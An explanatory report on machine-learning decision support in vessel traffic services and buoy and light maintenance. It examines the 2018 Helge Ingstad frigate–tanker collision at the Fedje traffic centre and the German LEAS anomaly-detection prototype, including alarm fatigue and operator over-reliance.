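# Machine learning in vessel traffic services and aids-to-navigation management: operational pitfalls

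## Vessel traffic centres, aids to navigation and the uses of machine learning

A vessel traffic service (VTS) is a shore-based service that monitors ships in a defined area, usually a port approach or a busy strait, and gives them information, advice, warnings or instructions by radio. An aid to navigation (AtoN) is a device outside the ship, such as a buoy, light, beacon or radio mark, that helps mariners fix their position or avoid danger. Authorities in both fields are now trying out machine-learning tools, whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Most of these tools are decision support, which means that the software detects, predicts or recommends and a person decides what to do.

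Many of the practical problems arise in that division of labour. People can trust the software too much or ignore it, its sensor data can become unreliable, and a person can have to take over a task from the software before they are ready.

Vessel traffic services (VTS) began with radar. Liverpool opened the world's first harbour surveillance radar in July 1948, and Long Beach, California, followed in March 1950, according to *Vessel Traffic Services*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, governments set up a VTS where they judge that traffic volume or risk justifies one, and they may make its use compulsory only within territorial seas. IALA, the intergovernmental body for aids to navigation (AtoN), writes the technical standards for VTS and AtoN.

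### An operator's watch

A VTS operator uses an electronic chart on which each ship appears as a symbol. Part of this picture comes from radar, which measures the range and bearing of anything that reflects its pulses. Radar can detect ships that transmit nothing, but the echoes don't identify them, and rain, waves and land produce echoes too. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite-navigation (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS set, so the reliability of an AIS report depends on the equipment on board. Cameras let the operator check at short range what a symbol represents. The operator talks to ships by VHF radio and can learn what they intend by listening to them talk to each other.

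The console normally combines radar and AIS into one track. Tracking software projects each radar track and each AIS report forward to the same instant, then compares position, course and speed. If the two agree within the sensors' expected errors, the software treats them as one ship and draws one symbol, with its position weighted towards the more precise source. If they disagree, the operator may see two symbols for one ship, or one symbol in the wrong place.

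Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work*, asked Swedish VTS operators what makes them suspicious. The operators named the vectors (lines on the chart that show a ship's course and speed), a speed that does not suit the ship's size and type, and an odd position in the fairway. They also become suspicious when they hear a ship fail to repeat a message back or reply slowly or unclearly, or when two ships misunderstand each other while agreeing how to pass.

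IMO Resolution A.1158(32), the 2021 update of IMO's 1997 VTS guidelines, covers what the operator may say to ships. Messages are of four kinds. Information is a fact, such as that a tanker is leaving its berth ahead. A warning points to a danger, such as shallow water on the ship's present course. Advice recommends an action, and an instruction requires one, such as waiting outside the fairway. The bridge should be in no doubt which kind of message it is receiving, and the operator can put the word itself ("warning", "advice") in front of the message, as provided in IMO's *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) Standard Phrases (including Emergency Services and Allied Services)*. In return, according to IALA's *Provision of a VTS* (2021), ships should send the reports that the VTS requires, take account of its information, advice and warnings, and comply with its instructions unless safety or the marine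 environment gives a reason not to.

The master remains responsible for navigating the ship. IMO made this explicit in 1985, when some in shipping feared that traffic centres would encroach on the master's authority, and Praetorius and colleagues still describe VTS as an advisory service. A timely alarm from a machine-learning tool may therefore have no effect, either because the operator doubts it or because the officer on the bridge does not act on the operator's call.

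### CPA and TCPA

The standard collision check on the console needs no machine learning. CPA, the closest point of approach, is how near two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until that happens. Put one ship at the centre of a map. Let r be the other ship's position relative to it, and v the other ship's velocity relative to it. Then:

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

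CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

Here r · v is the dot product: multiply the two east components, multiply the two north components, and add.

Suppose the other ship is 1 nautical mile east and 4 north, closing southward at 20 knots. Then r = (1, 4) and v = (0, −20), so r · v = −80 and |v|² = 400. TCPA is 80/400 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. By then the other ship has moved 4 miles south and is 1 mile due east, so CPA is 1 mile. An alarm typically sounds when both CPA and TCPA fall below limits the centre has chosen.

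The formula's weakness is that it assumes neither ship will turn. Suppose the first ship is at anchor. After six minutes the other is 2 miles north and 1 mile east of it, and the CPA is still a mile. If the moving ship then turns 27 degrees to starboard, it will head straight for the anchored ship and reach it in under seven minutes, but the formula can't show this danger until the turn has begun. In a winding channel, the formula can also cause false alarms, because the projected straight tracks of two ships may cross even though both ships are about to follow the bend.

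A model fitted to past AIS tracks could help where the turn is habitual, because it can extend a ship's track along the route that similar ships usually take. Past traffic does not predict a turn that ships do not normally make there, so the most a tool can do is flag it quickly.

### Looking after buoys and lights

AtoN management is slower work than a VTS watch, and most of it is planning and maintenance. An authority first decides which marks a waterway needs. IALA's *Technical Documents Catalogue* (2026) lists several methods for this, among them a waterway risk programme called IWRAP, a simpler procedure called SIRA for listing hazards and judging their probability and impact, and the use of AIS data over a chart to see where aids are needed. The authority then puts each aid in a category with a target for availability, the share of time for which the aid does its job. In its simplest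 form:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

A light that runs for 500 days between failures and takes 5 days to repair is available 99.0 per cent of the time. Cutting the repair time to one day raises availability to 99.8 per cent. To get the same gain from better equipment, the authority would need a light that fails one-fifth as often.

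The authority learns of some failures through remote monitoring, which can report battery voltage, whether the lamp is lit and where a buoy is. Position matters because a buoy that has dragged its anchor is "off station" and may lead ships into the danger it should mark. The authority learns of other failures when a mariner reports them or a crew visits. It must then send people, and often a vessel, when the weather permits, and warn mariners in the meantime. A good prediction could prevent an outage by letting the crew replace a battery before it dies.

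### What is in service, on trial or only on paper

People have proposed machine-learning tools for at least five jobs in this field: detecting unusual movement, predicting tracks and collision risk, classifying ships, transcribing radio speech and predicting AtoN failures. The evidence on who uses which tools comes largely from announcements by agencies, ports and suppliers, which are reliable about what tools exist but much less reliable about how well they work.

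The largest service is for detecting unusual vessel movement. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), the EU's technical agency for shipping, runs Integrated Maritime Services, which combines vessel tracking, satellite images and weather into one picture for national authorities. Its Automated Behaviour Monitoring component flags abnormal behaviour. EMSA's *Facts & Figures 2025* reports 8,592 users and 1,304 active monitoring algorithms. The service is clearly in use, but the algorithm count does not separate learned algorithms from fixed rules such as "alert me when a tanker enters this zone", which are also algorithms.

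The tools that EMSA itself labels as AI are newer and more modest. EMSA announced its first AI-supported pilot service in *Another step in the development of AI applications in IMS* (2023). Crews type their ship's destination into AIS by hand, and some ignore the recommended format. The service uses language processing to convert these entries into standard port codes. EMSA gave no error rate. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' review *EU restructures EMSA sharpening its maritime situational awareness role*, the agency's report for 2023 also mentioned a pilot component called "AI Maritime Awareness".

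Since then the agency has mostly described its AI work as planned or in development. EMSA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes automated and AI-based tools that it is developing with two other EU agencies to detect spoofing (false position signals) and to catch what detection in satellite images misses. In the May 2026 issue of Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, EMSA said it was "looking into" machine learning to sort and correlate incoming data. EMSA's *Outlook 2026* sets out plans for further work on the behaviour-monitoring models and, eventually, a round-the-clock European Maritime Awareness Centre with more automated processing.

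Within traffic centres themselves, anomaly detection is still being trialled or built. *LEAS* presents a demonstrator that its developers tested with VTS operators, using simulated traffic in the German Bight and the Baltic. AUTOMON, the Swedish research project behind the operator interviews above, ran from 2019 to 2021 and ended with a mock-up. India's Paradip port is building what DT Next's *IIT-M develops country's first AI-driven vessel traffic services system for Paradip port* calls the country's first AI-driven VTS. The plans include a digital assistant with voice alerts, predictions of movements in the channel and anomaly detection, though the anomalies listed are oil spills, noise and dust, not ships off course. The tower was still under construction at the time of the article.

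The clearest example of prediction in service is the forecasting of arrival times. In June 2026, Incheon Port Authority in South Korea launched a system that uses ships' positions and speeds to predict when they will reach the port's lock. PortNews' *Incheon port cuts vessel arrival forecast errors by 76% using AI* reports that ships' own arrival estimates were off by 18.8 minutes on average between Palmido Island and the lock, and that the system reduced this to 4.5 minutes in a five-month trial. Pilots, tugs and mooring crews wait less as a result. Incheon's success is weak evidence for using machine learning to forecast collisions, because an error there can lead to the loss of a ship rather than a delay. The Port of London Authority also has a new VTS system, which its supplier, Kongsberg (2025), describes as offering "decision-support tools". Such tools can be entirely rule-based, as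 a CPA alarm is, so the phrase alone does not show that London uses machine learning.

Ship classification is less developed. One project in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, tested more than ten algorithms for recognising vessels. Image recognition worked well enough for the researchers to identify preferred algorithms. Recognition from underwater sound made less progress because few recordings are available and they come from dissimilar hydrophones.

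Radio transcription is appealing because operators learn so much by ear. The AUTOMON operators asked for voice traces so that they could review what had happened before an alarm. But evidence that any named authority transcribes its VHF traffic in live service is hard to find. EMSA's port-code service works on typed text, which is far easier to process than accented speech over a noisy channel.

Recent official work on AtoN failures is groundwork for predicting them with machine learning. IALA's *Annual Report 2025* records the approval of a common protocol for connected lights, a guideline on using drones to manage AtoN and VTS infrastructure, and a revised guideline on maintenance strategy. Shared data formats like the protocol make it easier to collect the failure histories that a learned predictor needs. IALA has also had an introductory guideline on AI since 2022.

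The examples above are not a complete survey, and they do not indicate what software the large traffic centres in Singapore, Japan, China and Rotterdam run.

### Why authorities want them

Traffic growth is the reason ports give most readily. Paradip's chairman told DT Next that the port handles 150 million tonnes of cargo and expects 300 million next year. Saudi Arabia's state-managed ports handled 8.3 million containers (in twenty-foot units) in 2025, up 10.58 per cent, according to Arab News' *How AI could ease congestion at Saudi ports*. In the same article, Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, saw the most immediate value in combining arrival prediction with berth planning. He cautioned that software is poor at picking up the safety criteria that experienced staff know but rarely write down, a limitation that applies equally to a VTS.

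Praetorius and colleagues estimate that a VTS or ship reporting system monitors about a tenth of Sweden's 3,218 km of coast. Watching the rest by eye would take many more operators. Fatigue is also a concern. One operator in their study imagined a night shift, "four in the morning and I am tired", and liked the idea of an automatic first call going out while he worked out his own.

People ashore also miss some events. On 23 July 2018 the car carrier *Makassar Highway* left its planned route and ran aground off Västervik, on Sweden's Baltic coast, with a lone, disoriented officer on the bridge. Nobody ashore had noticed the wrong turn. Operators at the Södertälje VTS saw the ship lying still, outside their own area, and alerted the rescue centre. In two other official investigations that Praetorius and colleagues cite, information about a ship's deviation was available, but the shore service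 did not use it in time.

To assess how often earlier detection would help, the same researchers started with 759 incidents reported in Swedish waters between 2016 and 2019. They excluded personal accidents, small vessels and cases such as blackouts, where a call from shore would have come too late to matter. That left 35 groundings and 5 collisions, but only four of these 40 cases had an investigation report detailed enough to analyse. The argument for early warning is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from very few cases.

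### How the work goes wrong

Several of the examples that follow come from the AUTOMON evaluation, a "Wizard of Oz" test in which hidden people simulate software that does not yet exist. Four operators took part, each for about 20 minutes, and three of them had already helped in the earlier workshops. The results are decent evidence of what operators worry about, but they cannot show how operators would behave after six months with a working tool.

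Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a tool's output, or its silence, when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Silence is harder to guard against. The AUTOMON designers suggested that software could use past data to recognise when a ship's deviation is routine for that ship. Suppressing alarms on that basis would spare operators many unnecessary alarms. But a ferry that cuts the same corner every morning might one day do so with another vessel hidden behind the headland. No alarm would sound, and an operator who has come to treat a quiet screen as safe may not look at the vectors.

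Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful tool, usually because it raises too many false alarms. EMSA detects 152,787 individual vessels a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would raise about 153 false alarms daily. If it also caught all of three real emergencies, its sensitivity (the share of real events that raise an alarm) would be 100 per cent, but its precision (the share of alarms that are real events) would be just under 2 per cent. Operators would soon, understandably, stop checking the alarms. The AUTOMON participants wanted to see what an alarm was based on before they acted on it.

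Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a tool and the data it receives in use. New shipping lanes can cause it, as can a wind farm that pushes traffic into unfamiliar water. A tool's success can also cause it, by leading people to use the tool in new conditions. Incheon's 4.5-minute figure covers only the last stretch before the lock, but the port has since extended the service to ships more than 60 km away, and container-ship forecasts are due in December. A VTS operator who planned crossing traffic around the longer-range forecasts would be relying on an accuracy that the published trial figure does not establish.

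Degraded input means sensor data that are missing, delayed, noisy or false, whether or not the system flags the problem. In the earlier example, a ship was 1 mile east and 4 miles north. If its AIS position were a mile out and the ship were really due north, the console would still show a CPA of 1 mile when the true figure was zero. A learned predictor using the same AIS feed would inherit the error, however well it was trained, and the operator would be most likely to notice from a radar echo in a different place.

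Handover is the passing of a task from automation to a human, or back. In the AUTOMON simulation, the ship grounded within two minutes of the start, and the operators said they would need about 10 to 15 minutes. A ship at 20 knots covers two-thirds of a nautical mile in two minutes and 5 nautical miles in fifteen. In the time available, the operator has to understand the situation, perhaps on an unfamiliar stretch of coast, choose words that will not make things worse, and check that the ship has heard and is responding. They may also have heavy traffic to monitor in their own area. The operators asked what should happen if an alarm came from outside their area while a situation was developing inside it, and the project had no rule for this.

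## The Helge Ingstad collision, 2018: alarms that did not fit the work

At 04:01 on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* and the loaded oil tanker *Sola TS* collided in the Hjeltefjord, north of Bergen. The night was clear, and both ships were in the area covered by the Fedje VTS centre. Seven of the frigate's crew suffered minor injuries, and the frigate later ran aground and sank. No machine learning tool was involved, either ashore or on the ships. The centre's ordinary software could automatically plot a ship like the frigate and raise an alarm about it, but the centre was not using those functions.

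Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) draws on Fedje's radio and radar recordings, the tanker's voyage recorder and interviews. The recordings make the times reliable, but people's reasons for their actions come from memory. The frigate carried no voyage recorder, so less is certain about what happened on its bridge than at the centre.

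### The night at Fedje

Two operators share the watch at Fedje, one for the northern part of the area and one for the southern. Ships that broadcast AIS appear on their screens with a name and vector, but any other ship is only a radar echo until an operator plots it by selecting the echo so that the system tracks it and works out where it is heading. The frigate had its AIS in passive mode, receiving other ships' data but sending none. Norwegian naval vessels had mostly sailed this way since 2014, for security reasons.

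| Time | On the water | The operator for the northern area |
|---|---|---|
| 02:38 | The frigate phones the centre from about 4 nautical miles outside the area and gives its route | Sees an echo on an overview screen, assumes it is the frigate, and logs the call at 02:40 |
| 02:50 | The frigate enters the area | Does not plot it |
| 03:13 | The tanker's pilot radios that the ship is taking in its mooring lines at the Sture terminal | Is downstairs getting food; his colleague answers and tells him when he returns |
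| 03:45 | The pilot radios that the tanker is leaving; the frigate is 5.65 miles to the north | Acknowledges, zooms his main screen in on the terminal, sees three northbound ships and concludes that the tanker has time to turn |
| 03:58:03 | The pilot asks which ship is coming towards him | Replies at 03:58:30 that nobody has reported it and he has only an echo |
| 03:58:54 | The ships are less than a mile apart | Plots the echo and sees that the two ships are on course to collide |
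| 03:59:47 | The tanker has just begun a small turn to starboard | Remembers the phone call and tells the pilot that it is possibly *Helge Ingstad* |
| 04:00:02 | The frigate answers the pilot, who tells it to turn to starboard; it declines | Listens and does not intervene |
| 04:00:44 | The ships are about 250 metres apart | Calls: "Helge Ingstad, you must do something. You are getting very close." |
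| 04:01:03 | The tanker's engines are going astern | Tells the frigate that there will be a collision |
| 04:01:15 | The ships collide | |

The operator normally plotted ships as they came in, but this time he forgot. The screen layout probably made this easier to do. His main working screens reached only 1 to 1.5 miles beyond the boundary, so while he was thinking about the frigate's phone call, the ship was not yet on the screens where he would have plotted it. When it arrived twelve minutes later, nothing prompted him to plot it. It was also his first night shift after about a week off, and he had been awake since the previous morning. He felt well rested, but the investigators thought the hour had probably affected his attention. He was not overloaded, since the centre spoke to only 20 vessels in the four hours before the collision.

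The zoom at 03:45 made the omission worse because the new view showed more water south of the terminal than north of it and left out the frigate. The view was not changed again. Having seen no conflict, the operator did not tell other ships that a tanker was leaving, although Fedje's instructions specifically call for announcing departures. Staff at the centre told the investigators that the pilot handled that part of the voyage and that they did not find it natural to oversee it.

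His silence after 04:00 is easier to understand. The two ships were talking to each other, and he could not see why the frigate was refusing to turn. Accident Investigation Board Norway thought it possible that the frigate's officer would have obeyed a clearly marked instruction from the centre. An internal review of Fedje in June 2018, five months before the collision, had noted that operators seldom marked their messages this way.

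### How much time an alert would have left

For a reconstruction in April 2019, the investigators sent a sister frigate down the same fjord while *Sola TS* left the terminal again. They planned the distance between the ships minute by minute to match the night of the accident. The planned distance was 4.02 nautical miles at the point corresponding to 03:50 and 1.35 nautical miles at 03:58. These figures fit the recordings from the night well. The measured distance at 03:57:27 was 2,720 metres, or 1.47 nautical miles.

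On those figures, the ships closed 2.67 miles in eight minutes, an average closing speed of 20 knots. They closed faster towards the end, as the tanker gathered speed.

To be useful, a warning had to leave the frigate enough time to turn or stop. In a simulation that the investigators commissioned, *Helge Ingstad* could still have avoided the collision by putting its rudder hard to starboard at about 04:00:37, 38 seconds before impact. It would have cleared the tanker by 25 metres at most. Stopping in time would have required a decision 68 seconds before impact.

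An alert at 03:50 would have come more than ten and a half minutes before that last chance to turn, at the low end of the 10 to 15 minutes the AUTOMON operators said they would need. An alert at 03:58 would have come about two and a half minutes before it.

The pilot's call at 03:58 in effect gave the operator an alert. The operator took 51 seconds from the start of the call to plot the echo and another 53 to come up with a name. The frigate answered 15 seconds later, with 35 seconds left to turn, and its officer used that time to explain why it could not. The operator himself first called the frigate seven seconds after the last chance to turn had passed. A machine alarm at 03:58 would probably have changed very little, since the operator would still have had to plot the echo, identify the ship and call it.

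### Functions the centre had and did not use

The Fedje centre had no camera covering the Sture terminal, so the operator's only sign of the frigate was its radar echo. The centre's consoles run a system called C-Scope, which can plot targets automatically or let the operator plot them by hand. In practice, the centre relied on AIS for most ships and on the operator's memory for the rest.

The function most relevant to the accident lets a centre define a zone in which C-Scope automatically plots vessels that are not sending AIS. It can also raise warnings and alarms on those plots. The first Norwegian centre to use C-Scope had tested the function locally. According to the Norwegian Coastal Administration, which runs the country's five traffic centres, the function was not sufficiently adapted to the work of a VTS, so it stayed unused. Accident Investigation Board Norway made the same finding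 in much the same words, covering the warning and alarm functions as well as the automatic plotting.

That explanation is thin, and the investigators added little detail about what had gone wrong in the trial. The Coastal Administration wanted to adapt the function to each area's geography and weather as well as to the operators' tasks, which suggests that unwanted echoes were part of the problem. A function that plots echoes without a human choosing them will probably plot some from waves, rain or rocks. The investigators explained that a similar function on the frigate's bridge, which detected vessels automatically, was normally off in inshore waters because it would have set off many pointless and distracting alarms. Fedje may well have had the same reason, but nobody is on record as saying so.

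C-Scope also had a dead-reckoning function, which continues a ship's track at its last known course and speed when both radar and AIS lose it. This function too was unfit for daily use without further development. It might have helped somewhat that night, because a radar with technical problems lost the frigate for two to three minutes from 03:34:30.

A third function would have needed no alarm. Since August 2015, Fedje's system had been able to receive and display the encrypted AIS that warships can send. *Helge Ingstad* had the equipment to send it, and if the crew had switched to encrypted mode, the centre's screens would very probably have shown the frigate's name and vector from the start, as they did for other vessels. The navy and the Coastal Administration had discussed using encrypted AIS around Fedje, but the talks lapsed before producing any guidelines, partly because of a mistaken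 belief that the centre lacked the right encryption key.

With these functions out of use, the remaining safeguard was manual plotting. The investigators reasoned that AIS and electronic charts had led people to expect everyone to have a complete overview of the traffic, and that operators therefore plotted fewer ships by hand. This looks like over-reliance on ordinary automation, with operators treating the absence of a labelled symbol as the absence of a ship. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the timeline. The investigators concluded only that AIS "might" have had this effect at the centre, and they made no recommendation on the general point because they had no overview of other cases.

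Fedje's written instructions warned operators about military vessels sailing without AIS, but the warning covered only the waters around the Haakonsvern naval base, further south. Fedje had no other procedure for naval ships.

### What the Coastal Administration was asked to do

The Accident Investigation Board Norway addressed two of its fifteen recommendations to the Coastal Administration. The first was to review and improve how the agency monitors traffic, looking at manning, tasks and technical aids together. The second concerned the agency's procedures for giving ships traffic information. The board also recommended that the navy resume work with the Coastal Administration on encrypted AIS.

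By November 2019, a year after the collision, many of the Coastal Administration's measures were still unfinished. It was running controlled tests of automatic plotting with the equipment supplier and discussing dead reckoning with the same company. With the navy, it had begun work on guidelines for warships that sail through VTS areas without AIS. It was also revising its criteria for safe passing distances, work that had begun in spring 2018, before the accident. It planned to set clearer rules for what to tell other ships when a tanker moves, and to propose English for all radio traffic in VTS areas. The staff responsible for local training at the centres had completed an instructor course.

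The tests of automatic plotting address the central problem. Ordering the centres to switch the function on without these tests would have left operators with alarms that one centre had already tried and rejected, although it would have been quicker.

### The frigate and the tanker

The centre was only one of the causes, and not clearly the main one. Ten of the fifteen recommendations went to the navy and the defence ministry.

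Two officers on the frigate were handing over the watch between 03:45 and 03:53 when they noticed a brightly lit object by the terminal. It was the tanker *Sola TS*, but they took it for something fixed, perhaps a quay, a fish farm or a platform. Because they thought it was stationary, they did not track it on radar. The bridge system raised alarms only for tracked ships, so it gave none for the tanker. The relieving officer had held clearance as officer of the watch for about eight months and was supervising a bridge team that included two trainees. The starboard lookout's post was empty for several minutes while the crew took turns to eat.

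The investigators thought the alarms that did sound on the frigate had probably helped to draw the bridge team's attention to port, away from the tanker. The team acknowledged five between 03:56 and 03:59, all for ships on that side. When the pilot told the frigate to turn to starboard, its officer assumed that the call came from one of those ships and that a turn would bring the frigate too close to the "platform".

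*Sola TS* had left the quay with its forward deck lights on so that the crew could work. The lights made the tanker's navigation lights and signal lamp hard to pick out, though the shipping company disputes that they contributed to the collision. The tanker's crew had not plotted any other ship on radar. When the pilot finally reached the frigate, he gave the tanker's name but left out the one fact the officer was missing, that it was a tanker coming out from Sture.

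### Would a learned detector have helped?

A detector trained on AIS tracks, the usual data for such tools, would have had no data on the frigate. It would have received tracks from *Sola TS* and the other merchant ships nearby, but it probably would not have flagged any of them. The tanker was following the usual tanker route out of Sture, along the western side of the fjord, which a model trained on past traffic would have classified as normal.

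More training would not fix this. The Coastal Administration's database records 12,579 passages across a line just north of the terminal in 2018, but the count comes from AIS broadcasts. Naval vessels in passive mode do not appear in it, so a tool trained on these data would learn traffic patterns that leave out most of the warships in the fjord. Even with its AIS on, the frigate would not have been an anomaly, because it was on a standard route at its normal transit speed. Two ships can each behave normally and still collide, and detecting that depends more on checking pairs of ships, as CPA does, than on looking for strange behaviour. With the frigate's AIS on, the operator would also have had its name and vector on his screen without any learned tool.

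The case for a detector working on radar tracks is stronger, because the frigate did show up on radar, apart from the short gap at 03:34. But the centres had left off the function that turns radar echoes into tracks without an operator's help, and a learned detector would have needed that function, or a better version of it, to be running.

If the alarm was running, the CPA formula can estimate when it had something to detect. At 03:52 the pilot ordered a course of 350 degrees, with the tanker moving at 3.2 knots. The frigate was on about 158 degrees at 17 knots, and the reconstruction plan puts the tanker 3.36 miles from it on a bearing of 161 degrees. From these values, the formula gives a CPA of less than a tenth of a mile, ten minutes ahead. This estimate is rough because the tanker was still finishing its turn and the range comes from a plan. Still, a plain rule-based alarm, without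 machine learning, could have sounded about nine minutes before the collision.

It is less clear whether the operator would have believed the alert. Close passes are routine in that fjord. At 03:59 the nearest of the three northbound ships was only about 475 metres from the tanker and in no trouble. An alarm limit wide enough to catch the frigate early could easily have triggered alarms for harmless pairs of ships too, and an operator who hears such alarms every night learns to wait and see. Waiting would have seemed reasonable here. The operator had checked the traffic at 03:45 and found it clear, the alert would have concerned an unnamed echo outside his zoomed-in view, and even at 03:59:16 his screen briefly indicated that the frigate and the tanker would miss each other.

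Machine learning might help by separating dangerous close passes from routine ones well enough for a centre to leave the alarm on. How often such a detector would raise false alarms is a question for the LEAS prototype. But a model that raises no alarm for pairs of ships on their usual routes could also have missed these two.

If the operator had trusted an alert at 03:52, he would have had time to warn the frigate, even without knowing its name. The investigators pointed out that the pilot could have called all southbound vessels just north of the terminal, and the centre could have done the same. If either had announced that the tanker *Sola TS* was outbound from Sture and on a collision course, the frigate's officer would have learned what the bright lights were. The officer might still have doubted the message, but would have had eight minutes instead of half a minute to look again through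 the binoculars and at the radar.

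## The LEAS prototype: learned detection of unusual ship movements

An alarm like those that Fedje left unused helps only if operators are willing to keep it on, and that depends on how often it is wrong. LEAS, a German research prototype, is one of the few learned alarms for traffic centres with a detailed public record. Fraunhofer CML, a maritime research centre in Hamburg, built the AI modules, and operators from two Baltic traffic centres tried the whole system in a simulator in spring 2025. The developers have not reported a live trial or a false-alarm rate. Their papers are good evidence of how such a tool works and what operators think of it after a few hours. The best evidence on error rates comes from research on recorded AIS data that involved no operators.

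### What LEAS detects

The project, funded by the German research ministry, ran from January 2022 to April 2025 and aimed to prepare traffic centres for a mix of conventional and autonomous ships. The developers began by observing and interviewing operators, who already received plenty of alerts. Befort, Motz and colleagues (2025) write in the project's final report, *LEAS Landseitige Entscheidungsempfehlungen für Verkehrslagen mit hochautomatisierten bzw. autonomen Schiffen*, that operators found the hazard messages on their existing consoles too generic, badly sorted, unclear and too often trivial.

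*LEAS* describes software that works in three layers. It starts with objects, such as ships, buoys and wind farms. It then measures their properties and relationships, such as a ship's position or the CPA between two ships. When a measurement meets a set condition, the software registers a "situation", and it can combine several situations into a new one. The cycle repeats about once a second on a laptop.

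| Kind of situation | What the software checks | Where the criterion comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations | For each pair of ships, which is crossing, overtaking or obliged to give way | Written rules |
| Areas | Whether a ship is approaching or inside a charted area, such as a wind farm, anchorage or military practice area | Written rules and the electronic chart |
| Course and speed | Whether they are unusual for that place | Limits set by hand, or norms learned from past AIS data |
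| Collision risk | CPA and TCPA between two ships, or between a ship and a charted mark such as a buoy | Limits set by hand, or statistics from past data |
| Radio | Mayday calls, and agreements to pass "green to green" (starboard side to starboard side) | Learned speech recognition, followed by a search for the relevant content |

Most of LEAS is an expert system, a program that applies written rules. It uses machine learning to determine what course and speed are normal and to transcribe speech. The developers tested the transcription with a microphone instead of real VHF radio.

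The system shows the operator each situation with its cause and one of four levels: caution, warning, alarm or emergency alarm. The developers had also expected it to recommend specific manoeuvres, but they dropped the idea after discussions with operators and other experts. Instead, it gathers the information an operator needs to decide.

The software can combine AIS with radar, but in the set-up *LEAS* describes, the simulator supplied AIS data. With AIS data alone, the software could not have detected a ship like *Helge Ingstad*.

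### From AIS reports to an alarm

A typical movement detector, of which LEAS is a simplified case, goes through five steps.

The developer first cleans the AIS tracks, which contain many errors. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (Nielsen, 2025) used eight days of Danish data, at about 20 million rows a day. Speeds above 80 knots were faulty transmissions. Some positions were impossible, perhaps because of GPS jamming. One law-enforcement ship broadcast that it was under way using its engine although it had been moored for more than 48 hours. Nielsen removed the bad values, split each ship's data into separate trips wherever it had stopped for an hour or more, and dropped trips shorter than 200 metres. A tool on a live console can't discard data so freely, because an impossible position may be the first sign of a failing receiver.

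Next, LEAS learns what normal movement looks like by dividing the sea into hexagonal cells and fitting a curve to the courses and speeds of past ships in each cell. The curve has to allow for several peaks. In a channel where half the ships steer 090 degrees and half steer 270, the average course is 180, straight across the channel, which no ship there normally steers. LEAS therefore uses a Gaussian mixture model, which adds several bell curves together, so that each direction of traffic can have its own. The developers do not state how many months of AIS data they used.

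Neural networks can learn the same thing without a grid. Olesen's thesis on deep learning for surveillance operators describes networks that process a track one position at a time. Nobody has to label the tracks as normal or abnormal, so the training data can be very large.

In the third step, the network uses a ship's recent positions to predict the next ones. The fourth step is to measure the gap between the prediction and what the ship actually did:

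score = distance between predicted and actual position / typical prediction error in that place

In an invented example, a ship travels at 12 knots, covering a nautical mile in five minutes. If it turns 20 degrees just after the prediction, it will end up about 0.35 miles from its predicted position. In a straight lane, where predictions are typically off by 0.08 miles, the score is 4.3. Near a pilot boarding area, where ships often turn and predictions are typically off by 0.2 miles, the same turn scores only 1.7.

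Finally, the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A developer can choose the threshold by running past traffic through the detector and picking a score that only a small share of ordinary transits exceed. If the threshold is 3, the ship in the lane triggers an alarm and the ship near the pilot boarding area does not.

LEAS compares a ship's present course and speed with the ranges that cover most past ships in the same cell, without a prediction step. It flags the ship as "noticeable" if either value falls outside its range.

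### A ship leaves its lane

Busy waters often have a traffic separation scheme, in which the chart marks a lane for each direction of traffic. The simplest explicit rule raises an alert when a ship crosses the edge of its lane. The rule needs no training data, so it works from the first day, and the operator can see at once why it raised an alert.

The alert can also come late. If the ship in the example is half a mile from the edge when it makes its 20-degree turn, it will take a little over seven minutes to reach the edge and trigger the alert. A check on the ship's course could trigger one within a minute or so of the turn. That check doesn't need machine learning, because a programmer could write a rule that allows 15 degrees either side of the lane's direction. Machine learning is more useful where the chart marks no lane, or where ships of some kinds habitually leave the lane at a particular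 spot.

Neither method can determine why the ship is leaving. *LEAS* gives the example of a maintenance vessel that turns out of a lane towards an offshore wind farm. The learned norms flag its course as noticeable. One written rule identifies the ship as a maintenance vessel, and another detects that it is heading into the wind farm. The software combines these three facts, cancels the "noticeable course" flag and lowers the wind-farm alert from warning to caution.

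This is a sensible way to remove a false alarm, and the operator can trace each step. But it assumes that a maintenance vessel on its way to a wind farm is safe. If the officer on watch fell asleep on the approach, the vessel would still meet the three conditions and get the reduced alert.

### The simulator trials

The developers took care to fit the tool to the work. Schäfer, Motz and Befort (2025) warn in *Developing a Decision Support System for Vessel Traffic Services* that even the most advanced system can lead to serious mistakes if it does not suit its users' needs and working processes. Ten operators tried an early mock-up in 2024, and the final evaluation took place at the Warnemünde and Travemünde centres in March and April 2025.

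Twelve working operators took part in sessions of three to four hours. They used a VTS simulator with LEAS on an extra screen and went through three traffic scenarios of about 20 minutes each, two in the German Bight and one off Warnemünde. In the first scenario, they explored the system with little introduction while thinking aloud. The researchers paused the scenarios to ask questions about the traffic and the alerts. Three operators ran out of time before the end, and ten completed the usability questionnaire.

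Average scores were positive on every scale. Operators found the system easy to learn and said that it made dangerous situations stand out, which their current consoles largely did not. They also wanted functions that LEAS lacked, including a way to measure distances and CPA themselves. The developers had deliberately left some functions out because LEAS was an addition to the normal console. Still, to check a LEAS collision alert, an operator had to use another screen.

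A detector that is often wrong can still get good usability scores, particularly when the scenarios contain a dangerous event every few minutes, whereas nearly all traffic on a real watch is harmless. The developers report that LEAS detected every hazardous situation in the scenarios. But a high score on prepared cases is to be expected, because they had replayed a fixed set of recorded scenarios throughout development to catch detection errors. They did not count false alarms. They expect LEAS to help operators notice hazards sooner, but report no measurements of this.

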